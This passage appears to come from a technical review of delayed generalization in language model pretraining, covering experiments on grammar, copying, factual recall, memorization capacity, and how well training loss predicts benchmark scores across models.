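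They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions along which the average loss fell, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another case, noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved in the opposite direction to similar-looking phrases in lists.

These results support the idea that a smooth loss curve can hide many changes that happen at different times. But a sharp change along one direction does not necessarily mean that the model suddenly gained an ability. In many of these groups, the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth, so the model's actual predictions improved gradually. The method is also biased toward finding progress, because for each direction the researchers discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it. In the addition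 experiment, this removed an average of 2,361 out of 5,000 tokens.

POLCA in its current form cannot predict changes in advance, because it builds its set of directions from checkpoints across the whole run, then drops those along which the average loss did not fall between the first checkpoint and the last. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect the computation needed to find the directions and the need for frequent checkpoints to be obstacles for larger models. They took measurements every 20 steps in the addition experiment, while OLMoE's public checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart.

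## Grammar, copying and facts in controlled pretraining experiments

Researchers who train a small model themselves can save checkpoints as often as they like and search all of its training data. They can then compare how well the model does on examples from that data and on similar examples that were not in it, which the OLMoE study does not do. Their models are much smaller than OLMoE, and each experiment tests one narrow skill, such as grammar, copying or recalling facts.

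### Sentence structure in a small repeated dataset

The earliest of these experiments used artificial English rather than web text. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained models with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps on sets of 100,000 examples. One task was to turn a statement into a question. A model can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the correct rule. Both rules gave the same answer on every training question.

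*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which later used the same task, gives "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" as an example that distinguishes the rules. Moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the correct rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

In Murty and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the familiar kind of question leveled off early, when average accuracy on questions that need the correct rule was still below 40%. By the end of training, average accuracy on those questions had risen to a little under 90%. On a second task, changing the tense of a verb, accuracy rose from below 50% to a little under 80%. Earlier studies had stopped training when accuracy on familiar sentences leveled off, and concluded that ordinary transformers fail at such tasks. Models of medium depth succeeded most often.

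This is close to classical grokking, but the model may have moved from one general rule to another instead of starting with rote memory, because the first-auxiliary rule also fits every training question. Longer training does not guarantee that move. When Qin and colleagues removed all sentences with a clause inside the subject, such as "who doesn't sing", from the question task's training data, none of 50 runs learned the correct rule. With some data mixtures, accuracy on questions where the two rules give different answers rose and fell during training, while the training loss and accuracy on familiar questions stayed stable.

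### Grammar in web text

Muckatira and colleagues looked for a similar lag in ordinary pretraining. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on C4, a corpus of English web pages, for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and trained the 60-million-parameter model three times from different random starting points.

The researchers tested the model on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of sentence pairs. In one pair, "Raymond is selling this sketch" is acceptable and "Raymond is selling this sketches" is not. The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. From each sentence the researchers extracted a critical phrase, the shortest stretch of words that contains both the difference and the context needed to judge it. Here the phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair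 is exposed if either phrase occurs word for word in the text the model was trained on during the 2,000 steps, and unexposed otherwise.

The lag is the difference between the first checkpoints at which the model gets 80% of each group right:

$$\Delta t = t_{\text{unexposed}}(80\%) - t_{\text{exposed}}(80\%)$$

If the exposed pairs reach 80% at step 500 and the unexposed pairs at step 800, the lag is 300 steps. The table gives the results for the 60-million-parameter model.

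| Grammatical pattern | Exposed / unexposed pairs | Lag in each run (steps) | p-value in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 ("this sketch", not "this sketches") | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 0.001, 0.003, 0.087 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 ("Paula references", not "Paula reference") | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 ("students perform", not "student perform") | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, none measured | 0.001, 0.001 |
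| Irregular verbs ("the mushroom went bad", not "gone bad") | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 |
| Sentences with "there" ("there is soon to be", not "there is willing to be") | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 0.024, 0.030, 0.002 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 883 / 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.682, 0.911, 0.706 |

One value is missing because the unexposed pairs did not reach 80% in that run.

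The p-values come from a permutation test. With only 127 pairs, a score near 80% varies by about 3.5 percentage points through chance, which could shift the measured lag by several checkpoints. The researchers therefore shuffled the pairs into random groups of the same sizes 1,000 times and measured the lag each time. If $c$ of the random splits have a lag at least as long as the real one, the p-value is $(c+1)/1001$. A p-value of 0.001 means that no random split had a lag that long.

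Only six of BLiMP's 67 sets were suitable for the experiment. The researchers dropped 19 because accuracy was already high in the first 300 steps and 27 because it never reached 80%. Six more had no usable short phrase, and another nine had fewer than 100 exposed pairs or had unexposed pairs that stayed below 80%. The researchers limited their main analysis to five of the six remaining sets, those with a significant lag in at least two runs. Because those five were chosen for having a lag, five out of six is a fairer count than five out of five. The selection may also have excluded sets with no lag, which the model learned almost at once, and sets with very long lags, whose unexposed pairs never reached 80%.

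The lag also appeared in the other two model sizes. On most sets, the 35-million-parameter model reached 80% on unexposed pairs before the 130-million-parameter one. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less capacity and so has to find general patterns sooner. But they trained the largest model at half the learning rate, which could also have slowed it down.

### Why exposed pairs may have been easier

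The lag appeared well before any plateau, while the training loss was falling from 7.59 nats at step 100 (a perplexity of almost 2,000) to 4.00 nats at step 2,000 (a perplexity of about 55).

The unexposed pairs tested familiar grammar in unseen phrases, since a model that never read "this sketch" will have read "this house" many times. The split is also imprecise. Because the search covers the whole run, a pair counts as exposed at step 300 even if its phrase first appears at step 1,900. A pair can also count as exposed because its unacceptable phrase appears in the training text, since "student perform" occurs in the correct question "Did the student perform well?" These errors make the two groups more alike, so they would probably shorten the measured lag.

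Word frequency is a more serious problem, because phrases that turn up in 200 million tokens tend to consist of common words. A model could learn that "house" is singular before it learns that a rarer noun is, even if it applied the same agreement rule to both. The permutation test does not rule this out, because shuffling spreads the rare words over both groups. Muckatira and colleagues cite evidence that word popularity has little effect on grammar scores in fully trained models, but the lag occurs at the start of training, when rare words are probably at their greatest disadvantage. A stronger experiment would train one model on the full corpus and another on a copy without the chosen phrases, then compare them on the same pairs.

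There is little sign that harder patterns had longer lags. The unexposed sentences with "there" took longest to reach 80%, at a median of 1,100 steps, but their lags were shorter than those for irregular verbs.

The change was also more gradual than a threshold suggests. For the first determiner set, the log-probability of the acceptable sentence minus that of the unacceptable one averaged −2.34 at step 200, when the model preferred the unacceptable sentence in 83% of pairs. The average difference rose to −0.82 at step 400, 0.57 at step 600 and 3.12 at step 2,000.

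### What changed inside the grammar models

Muckatira and colleagues also measured the code length of the acceptable phrases in the unexposed pairs, which is the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over a phrase's tokens. A phrase of two tokens with probabilities of 1/8 and 1/4 has a code length of 3 + 2 = 5 bits. Code length fell mostly before the unexposed pairs reached 80% and changed little afterward. They conclude that the model was learning the grammatical pattern during the early fall. However, about three quarters of the fall in training loss between steps 100 and 2,000 had also happened by step 600, so code length would have dropped early for almost any phrase.

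For a second measurement, the researchers took the difference between the model's internal representations of the acceptable and unacceptable sentence in each exposed pair, and averaged these differences to get a single direction. They then checked how well this direction separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences in the unexposed pairs. Separation improved clearly for three of the five patterns. Irregular verbs were already separable early on. Separation for the second subject-verb set stayed close to chance even though accuracy on it rose, so this direction does not capture everything the model uses to choose the acceptable sentence.

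The difference vectors also spread over more directions after the unexposed pairs had reached 80%, but in OLMo-2 and Pythia, representations of web text became concentrated in fewer directions during much of the later training. These results are compatible because the grammar study covered only differences between paired sentences, and at a much earlier stage of training.

The clearest internal change was in attention. An attention head passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, using weights that add up to 1. In one head, the changed noun's average weight on its determiner (for example, "sketch" on "this") rose by about 0.8 between step 100 and the checkpoint where the unexposed pairs reached 80%. For the other patterns, the largest increases were between 0.35 and 0.63, mostly in different heads.

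These heads attend to the word that decides the grammar, so they are plausible parts of the mechanism. But the researchers chose the largest increase among 64 heads and did not test whether switching any of them off lowered accuracy. Step 100 is also so early that nearly everything in the model would have changed since then, whether or not exposed and unexposed pairs differed.

### Copying from earlier in the text

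In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of text. They tested its ability to copy using random tokens, so that familiar phrases would give it no advantage. Each test input contained 50 random sequences, averaging 18 tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to continue with the next six tokens of that sequence.

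The training loss leveled off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion tokens and surged at about 15 billion. In models trained with half or twice the batch size, copying developed after the same number of updates, about 38,000, although the model with the smaller batches had trained on a quarter as many tokens as the other. The loss depended more on the number of tokens than on the number of updates, so two models with similar losses could differ greatly in how well they copied.

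The researchers connect the surge with induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a page mentions "Kestrel Lane" and later comes to "Kestrel" again:

1. A head in an earlier layer passes information about each token to the next position, so the representation of "Lane" now includes the fact that "Kestrel" came before it.
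2. At the second "Kestrel", a head in a later layer gives most of its attention to the position that carries this information, which is "Lane".
3. That head copies "Lane" to the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

Lv and colleagues scored every attention head by how strongly it attended to the right position and how reliably it copied the content there. High scores appeared first in shallow layers and later in deeper ones. They compared this progression with Wang and colleagues' experiment on combining facts, where the general solution also needed circuits in the upper layers.

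The first induction heads probably formed long before the surge, however. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of tokens a model reads before they form depends on the number of sequences in a batch, $B$, and the number of tokens in each sequence, $C$, but not on the size of the model:

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

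The formula matched observations on models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.986. Lv and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and for that setup the formula predicts that the first induction heads form after about 0.4 billion tokens. Their loss took more than ten times as many tokens to level off, and the surge came after more than 30 times as many. The surge may reflect better or additional induction heads, but not the first ones. The formula also implies that doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23%, which does not fit the copying experiment, where the number stayed constant at 38,000.

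The scoring may have made the surge look sharper than it was. An answer counts only if the model correctly copies all six tokens of the continuation. If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it gets all six right 1.6% of the time. This rises to 12% at 0.7 and 53% at 0.9. A steady improvement in copying single tokens would therefore look like a long period of low scores followed by a jump.

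In response to reviewers, Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their training loss did not saturate as it does in classical grokking, because other skills kept improving. They argue that copying on the training text still saturated early. Their evidence is a score that measures how much a model's predictions improve later in a passage, when it has more text to draw on. This score settled after about 4,000 steps, or 1.85 billion tokens. But ordinary text rarely requires a model to copy a string of random tokens, so getting better at this would hardly change the score. The delay is better described as the time between using context well in ordinary text and passing the much harder test of copying random tokens.

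They also tried dropout and weight decay, which encourage grokking in small networks. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made the surge come at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, and both techniques raised the final accuracy. These results fit their interpretation but are weak evidence for it, since both techniques often help networks that do not grok.

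### The plateau before factual recall

Copying uses information in the text, whereas recalling a fact uses information stored in the weights. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters on short biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes: date of birth, place of birth, university, major, employer and current location. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For every person, the researchers used 20 of these in training and kept five for testing, so the model could not answer test questions correctly by remembering a sentence. They generated a new biography each time a person came up.

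They measured attribute loss, the loss on the words that state the attributes. A model that has learned nothing about individuals can still learn that a birthplace is one of 800 cities. If it gives each city a probability of 1/800, its loss on a birthplace is $\ln 800$, or 6.7 nats. The "no knowledge" baseline is the average of such values over the six attributes, and a model can do better only by learning something about particular people.

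The attribute loss quickly dropped to the baseline, stayed there for a long time, then fell again as the model learned where each person was born. The same three phases appeared when the researchers changed the learning rate, weight decay, batch size or model size, and even when they replaced attention with a different mechanism.

During the plateau, attention to the person's name rose steadily while the attribute loss stayed flat. To recall a birthplace, the model has to connect the word it is predicting with the name earlier in the sentence. Until the attention heads make this connection, the training signal from a wrong birthplace prediction is spread over irrelevant words and does little to improve what the model stores about the name.

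An experiment by Zucchet and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a new model from scratch but replaced its attention weights with those that an already trained copy produced on the same text. When the copy came from after the plateau, the new model learned the facts without a plateau. Copies from steps 500 and 1,000 slowed learning more than an untrained copy did, probably because the model at that stage attended to the type of attribute and neglected the name. This is stronger evidence than most of the internal signals researchers have proposed for large models, because changing the model's attention changed the delay.

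The experiment shows that a skill can appear suddenly after a flat stretch of loss without earlier memorization. At the baseline, the model had not fitted the facts in its training text at all, so there was no gap between training and test performance to close. The attribute loss also showed exactly when learning began. The average loss on a web corpus would hide such a change, but a loss restricted to the right tokens could still be a good guide to when a model acquires a skill.

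The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, apparently because the model could build the recall mechanism on the frequent ones and then use it for everyone. When training began with a small group and then moved to the whole population, the model could recall more facts at the end, but too much repetition led to overfitting. Once the model began to recall facts, it also gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data.

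### Memory capacity and the start of generalization

Perhaps a model generalizes because it runs out of room to memorize text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by first measuring how much a model can store. They trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704, and no sequence helps predict another. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences.

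To separate memorization from general knowledge of language in real text, Morris and colleagues compared the trained model with a reference model trained on much more data. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. As the training set grew, the total memorized rose until it neared the model's capacity, then fell. Loss on held-out text rose as the size of the training set approached that capacity and fell quickly once it exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model that can't store every passage has to save space by storing what the passages share.

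They say that "grokking" begins at this point, but they compared separate models, each trained on a different amount of data. The pattern they found, in which held-out loss gets worse and then better as a model or dataset grows, is usually called double descent. This result does not show that any one model generalized late in its own training.

The 3.6-bit figure also depends on extensive repetition, since the models trained for a million steps on the same sequences. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate for facts, which was 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100. A model that trains on most of its corpus only once will store much less of it.

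Capacity cannot explain the delays in OLMoE. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model's 6.9 billion parameters could store about 25 billion bits. At a loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, that is roughly 9 billion tokens of text, which OLMoE had read by about step 2,000. The math problems in the matched groups became reliably solvable between steps 125,000 and 855,000, long after the text had exceeded that capacity.

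Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the role of capacity within single runs, using division modulo a prime number. A model with room to memorize its training equations might be expected to do so first and generalize later. Yet many models with capacity well above the size of the dataset generalized at once. A consistent delay appeared only in larger models, at roughly the size where fitting random answers became faster than learning to divide. The time needed to fit random answers depended mainly on the fraction $f$ of the model's capacity that the data would take up:

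$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f} \text{ epochs}$$

Memorizing data takes about 37 epochs when the data would fill a tenth of the model's capacity and about 3,100 when it would fill half. The fits also predicted that no model size would consistently show a delay for primes above about 168, because models would always learn the rule fast enough to prevent one. For the primes 197 and 199, no tested size showed a delay in all ten runs.

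This competition resembles circuit efficiency but depends on speed instead of weight size. A web corpus is hundreds of times larger than a model's capacity. If the result carries over to language models, they cannot quickly memorize the corpus and should not grok it as a whole. A short passage that occurs thousands of times could be an exception.

### How the delays compare

The experiments use different starting and end points for the delay, as the table shows.

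| Experiment | What counts as fitting | What counts as generalizing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure (Murty and colleagues) | Accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levels off | Accuracy rises on sentences that need the correct rule | Gradual rise within 300,000 steps |
| Grammar in web text (Muckatira and colleagues) | 80% of exposed pairs correct | 80% of unexposed pairs correct | 0 to 900 steps, or up to about 90 million tokens |
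| Copying (Lv and colleagues) | Training loss levels off | Accuracy surges on random sequences | About 10 billion tokens |
| Facts (Zucchet and colleagues) | Attribute loss reaches the baseline, with no facts learned | Attribute loss falls below the baseline in new wordings | Nearly proportional to the number of people |
| Capacity (Morris and colleagues) | The model's capacity is full | Held-out loss improves with more training data | None, since each dataset size has its own model |

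Only the two grammar experiments compare the same task on familiar and unfamiliar examples, as the original grokking experiment did. Of the two, only the one with repeated artificial data has a long period in which performance on the familiar examples has stopped improving. The lags in web text, at most 90 million tokens, are thousands of times shorter than the 0.5 to 2 trillion tokens reported for OLMoE, so they offer little support for delays on that scale.

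The experiment on facts provides the best evidence of what lengthens a delay, because the researchers varied the number of people directly instead of inferring difficulty from the model's loss. Doubling the number of people made the plateau nearly twice as long. It also halved how often each person appeared but left each fact as simple as before, so rarity alone can delay learning.

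## How well loss predicts benchmark performance across models and training runs

Average loss barely changes when a model learns a skill that matters for only a few tokens. If a skill affects 0.1% of tokens and the loss on them falls from 3.0 to 0.5 nats, the average loss falls by only 0.0025 nats. A 0.0025-nat improvement on every token would lower the average just as much without giving the model any new skill.

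This argument limits what we can infer from a change in the loss, but the level of the loss might still predict ability. If models that train on the same data learn the same skills in the same order, two models with a loss of 2.1 nats will have roughly the same skills, even if no single skill visibly changed either loss curve. The loss would then measure how far training has progressed. Experiments testing this have given conflicting results, largely because researchers held different things constant.

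### From token probabilities to test scores

Even the loss on a test's correct answers does not translate directly into a score. As in the copying experiment, when a test accepts only exact matches, the score can jump suddenly while the model improves steadily on single tokens. A model that samples from its own probabilities produces a ten-token reference answer 0.7% of the time at a loss of 0.5 nats per answer token, and 37% of the time at 0.1.

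On a multiple-choice test, only the ranking of the options matters. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.05 and the most likely wrong option 0.04, it answers correctly. If further training raises these probabilities to 0.20 and 0.25, the loss on the right option falls from 3.0 to 1.6 nats, but the model now gets the question wrong.

These effects are central to a dispute about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, which means that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the apparent jumps come from the choice of metric. As an article from Stanford HAI explains, exact match gives a sum with one wrong digit the same score as a wildly wrong answer, which hides the gradual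 progress of small models. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced an apparent jump in a vision model by scoring it in the same harsh way. Small test sets can also hide progress, because a model that solves one problem in 500 will often score zero on 100 problems.

If this explanation is right, the loss on the answer tokens would fall before the benchmark score rises. The average loss over the whole corpus would still not reveal this improvement.

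### Models with the same loss and different abilities

To test whether loss determines ability, researchers need models that have the same loss but differ in some other way. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) created such models by training on artificial text whose lowest possible loss they could calculate. They generated one dataset from a random grammar (lowest possible loss 3.196 nats), one from a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of hidden states determines the tokens (3.758 nats), and one from OPT, an existing language model, restricted to 2,000 common tokens (1.865 nats). They could generate unlimited fresh text, so the models could not overfit.

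The models had 2 million to 730 million parameters and learned to fill in hidden tokens rather than to predict the next one. The researchers tested how useful the models' internal representations were for other tasks, such as identifying a grammatical symbol at a given position. They did this by training the whole model further or by training only a linear classifier on its representations.

The table compares three ways of reaching nearly the same loss on the grammar data. Adversarial training also aimed to make the model worse at later tasks without raising its loss. The lookup table is a theoretical model that represents a sentence as the exactly correct token probabilities.

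| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best possible loss and the worst accuracy. Loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, and many different internal representations can produce the same probabilities. At almost equal loss, larger models outperformed smaller ones by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three datasets.

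Accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss had converged, by 1.6 points in a model trained on the grammar data and by 4.0 points in one trained on the hidden Markov data. This is a clearer case of learning on a plateau than anything in the OLMoE study, because here the loss had almost no room left to fall. But it is not classical grokking, because the models trained only on fresh text.

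### Flatness of the loss surface

Liu, Xie and colleagues found that a property called flatness tracked these differences. A model is in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. The researchers measured this by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. If random noise with standard deviation $s$ is added to every weight of a model at its lowest loss, the expected rise is approximately

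$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\epsilon)] - L(\theta) \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(H)$$

On a third grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarially trained model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The same small amount of noise would therefore raise the adversarially trained model's loss about 2.4 times as much as the normally trained model's. Among models of different sizes with nearly the same loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

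Their theory explains why a model might continue to move toward flatter regions after its loss has converged. Text is never fully predictable, so each batch still pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, even when the average push is zero, and the weights wander among solutions with the same loss. This variation between batches is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, which produces a slow drift toward flatter solutions. The drift takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate means it takes four times as many steps.

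The theory covers plain stochastic gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW. It also requires a model to reach the lowest possible loss, which Liu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge is currently out of reach on real large-scale data. Their proof that the flattest solution is the most useful one covers only a single-layer transformer that learns sequences of matching brackets. The experiments show that equal loss does not guarantee equal ability, but they do not show that flatness explains the late gains of a model like OLMoE.

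### More experts can lower the loss and harm reasoning

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a mismatch in more realistic models. They trained a large set of mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of which were mathematics. The models had 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active for each token. Sparsity is the share of experts that stay inactive:

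$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{active experts}}{\text{total experts}}$$

Increasing the number of experts from 8 to 256 while keeping two active raises sparsity from 75% to 99.2%. This adds many parameters but hardly changes the computation per token.

Adding experts lowered the training loss and the held-out loss. Scores on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, improved along with the loss. Scores on GSM8K's school mathematics problems improved up to a certain number of experts and then got worse, even though the pretraining loss was still falling. Scores on programming tests followed the same pattern in models trained on a mixture with more code.

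A harsh metric cannot explain this result, because the loss on the correct GSM8K answers also began to rise. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems raised scores but did not remove the decline, so the decline was not just due to a lack of later training. Taking the most common of 128 answers to each problem also raised scores without removing the decline. When the researchers removed GSM8K problems and their synthetic derivatives from the pretraining data, the pattern remained in the pretrained models, although it changed somewhat after reinforcement learning.

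Nakamura and colleagues suggest two causes. Reasoning may need more computation per token, since models with more active experts reasoned better even at the same pretraining loss. It may also need more training data per parameter, since scores on reasoning tests peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. Factual recall benefited from extra parameters well beyond that. The best number of experts for reasoning might therefore be higher with a much larger corpus.

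Among models with the same architecture and 16 experts, a lower learning rate and smaller initial weights also gave better reasoning at the same training loss, while factual recall hardly changed. This resembles how large initial weights delayed generalization in small networks, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

The learning-rate results also weaken the case for using flatness as a general guide. Higher learning rates produced flatter models, as measured by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix related to the Hessian, but models trained at lower rates reasoned better. The findings do not directly contradict each other, because the two research groups measured flatness differently and Nakamura and colleagues' models were far from the lowest possible loss. Still, a developer could not assume that the flatter of two models with the same loss reasons better.

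### When longer pretraining makes later training harder

A lower loss can also come with worse performance after fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test. It was also about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, roughly the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

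The checkpoints came from one run, and its falling learning rate could have affected the results. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. With more pretraining, the perplexity after adding noise fell at first, while the gains from pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity, and then rose when they no longer did. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

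They derived the effect mathematically for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but noise now has one more feature to distort. With noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ and a network of width $d$, the loss after adding noise changes by at least

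$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 2. Learning a feature of strength 5 lowers the loss by 25 and adds 10 in damage from noise, so learning it helps overall. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by only 1 and adds 2 in damage, so it hurts overall.

Sensitivity to noise is closely related to flatness, so the models of Springer and colleagues became less flat as they trained, while those of Liu, Xie and colleagues became flatter. The results probably differ because Springer and colleagues' models were still learning new features, whereas Liu, Xie and colleagues' models had already reached the lowest loss. Springer and colleagues also see no contradiction, since web-scale pretraining rarely converges.

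How much this matters in practice depends on the fine-tuning. A lower learning rate can reduce the damage, but the model may then learn the new task less well. When the researchers chose the best learning rate for the new task, longer pretraining eventually harmed performance on two of six tasks and, for four of the six, raised the fine-tuned model's perplexity on web text. They saw no decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, which had also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters could explain the difference, since OLMo-1B declined beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter and the larger models had reached only about 430.

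The OLMoE study instruction-tuned every checkpoint before testing it. If later checkpoints were more sensitive to this tuning, their scores would have been lower, so sensitivity cannot explain why the scores rose. It could have made some of the reported gains look smaller than they were.

### Models of different sizes on one curve

The strongest evidence that loss does predict performance comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, using the same corpus, tokenizer and architecture. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which gave them about 200, whereas the OLMoE study appears to have used four to six for each correlation. They tested the models on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks by prompting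 them, without fine-tuning.

Du and colleagues plotted scores against training loss, and the points from all three models fell on the same curve. Step count, a baseline missing from the OLMoE study, cannot explain this, because after the same number of tokens the 32-billion-parameter model has a lower loss and higher scores than the smallest one. At the same loss, their scores are about equal. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion training tokens, also followed common curves, as did most of the published results for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The exception was the largest LLaMA model, which did worse than smaller ones at the same loss early in its training. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing of the published charts distorted those points.

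The loss averaged over both languages predicted the scores in each, although only about a fifth of the corpus was Chinese and so Chinese text had little weight in the average. The models apparently learned the two languages at a similar pace, which fits the idea that the loss indicates how far training has progressed.

Eight benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell, with Spearman correlations of −0.95 to −1.00. At all three model sizes, scores on the other four (GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, and the exam-question collections MMLU and C-Eval) stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. None of the 28 smaller models got past chance on these four tests.

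Du and colleagues therefore propose to define an emergent ability by loss instead of size: models with a higher loss lack it, and models with a lower loss have it. With a fixed amount of data, the loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ approximately as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no model size can remove. A threshold in the loss is then also a threshold in size. With invented values of 1.7 for $L_\infty$, 10 million for $N_0$ and 0.3 for $\alpha$, a model needs about 100 million parameters to reach 2.2 nats and about 550 million to reach 2.0.

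To check whether the thresholds came from the metric, the researchers also scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the models gave to the right option. That probability also stayed at chance level until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities over all options, improved earlier but stayed no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25. The researchers did not repeat this check on GSM8K, where a long solution has to end in exactly the right answer and the metric is more likely to produce a threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not others.

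Late learning of the multiple-choice format, which affected OLMoE's MMLU score, could also produce a threshold on exam questions. But RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to RACE being easier, since it supplies a text that contains the answer. They also see a possible connection with grokking, because a model may have fitted some patterns in its data, such as addition, while it is still far from fitting the whole corpus. This is close to the idea of local grokking, but they did not test it, since they measured only the average loss and not the loss on particular groups of text.

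### Predicting scores from the training budget

If benchmark scores follow the loss, and the loss follows the amount of computation, developers might predict the scores from computation directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training experiments, in which the largest models had 17 billion parameters. For runs with 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted the following relationship separately for each benchmark:

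$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and $Q$ is accuracy. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

They fitted the constants on smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. They also compared this direct method with the usual two-stage one, which first predicts the loss on the correct answers and then converts it into accuracy. In that comparison, the average error was 1.5 points for the direct method and 4.4 to 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. The two-stage method did worse because small errors in the predicted loss grew when it was converted into accuracy,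 even though loss and accuracy were closely related in their models.

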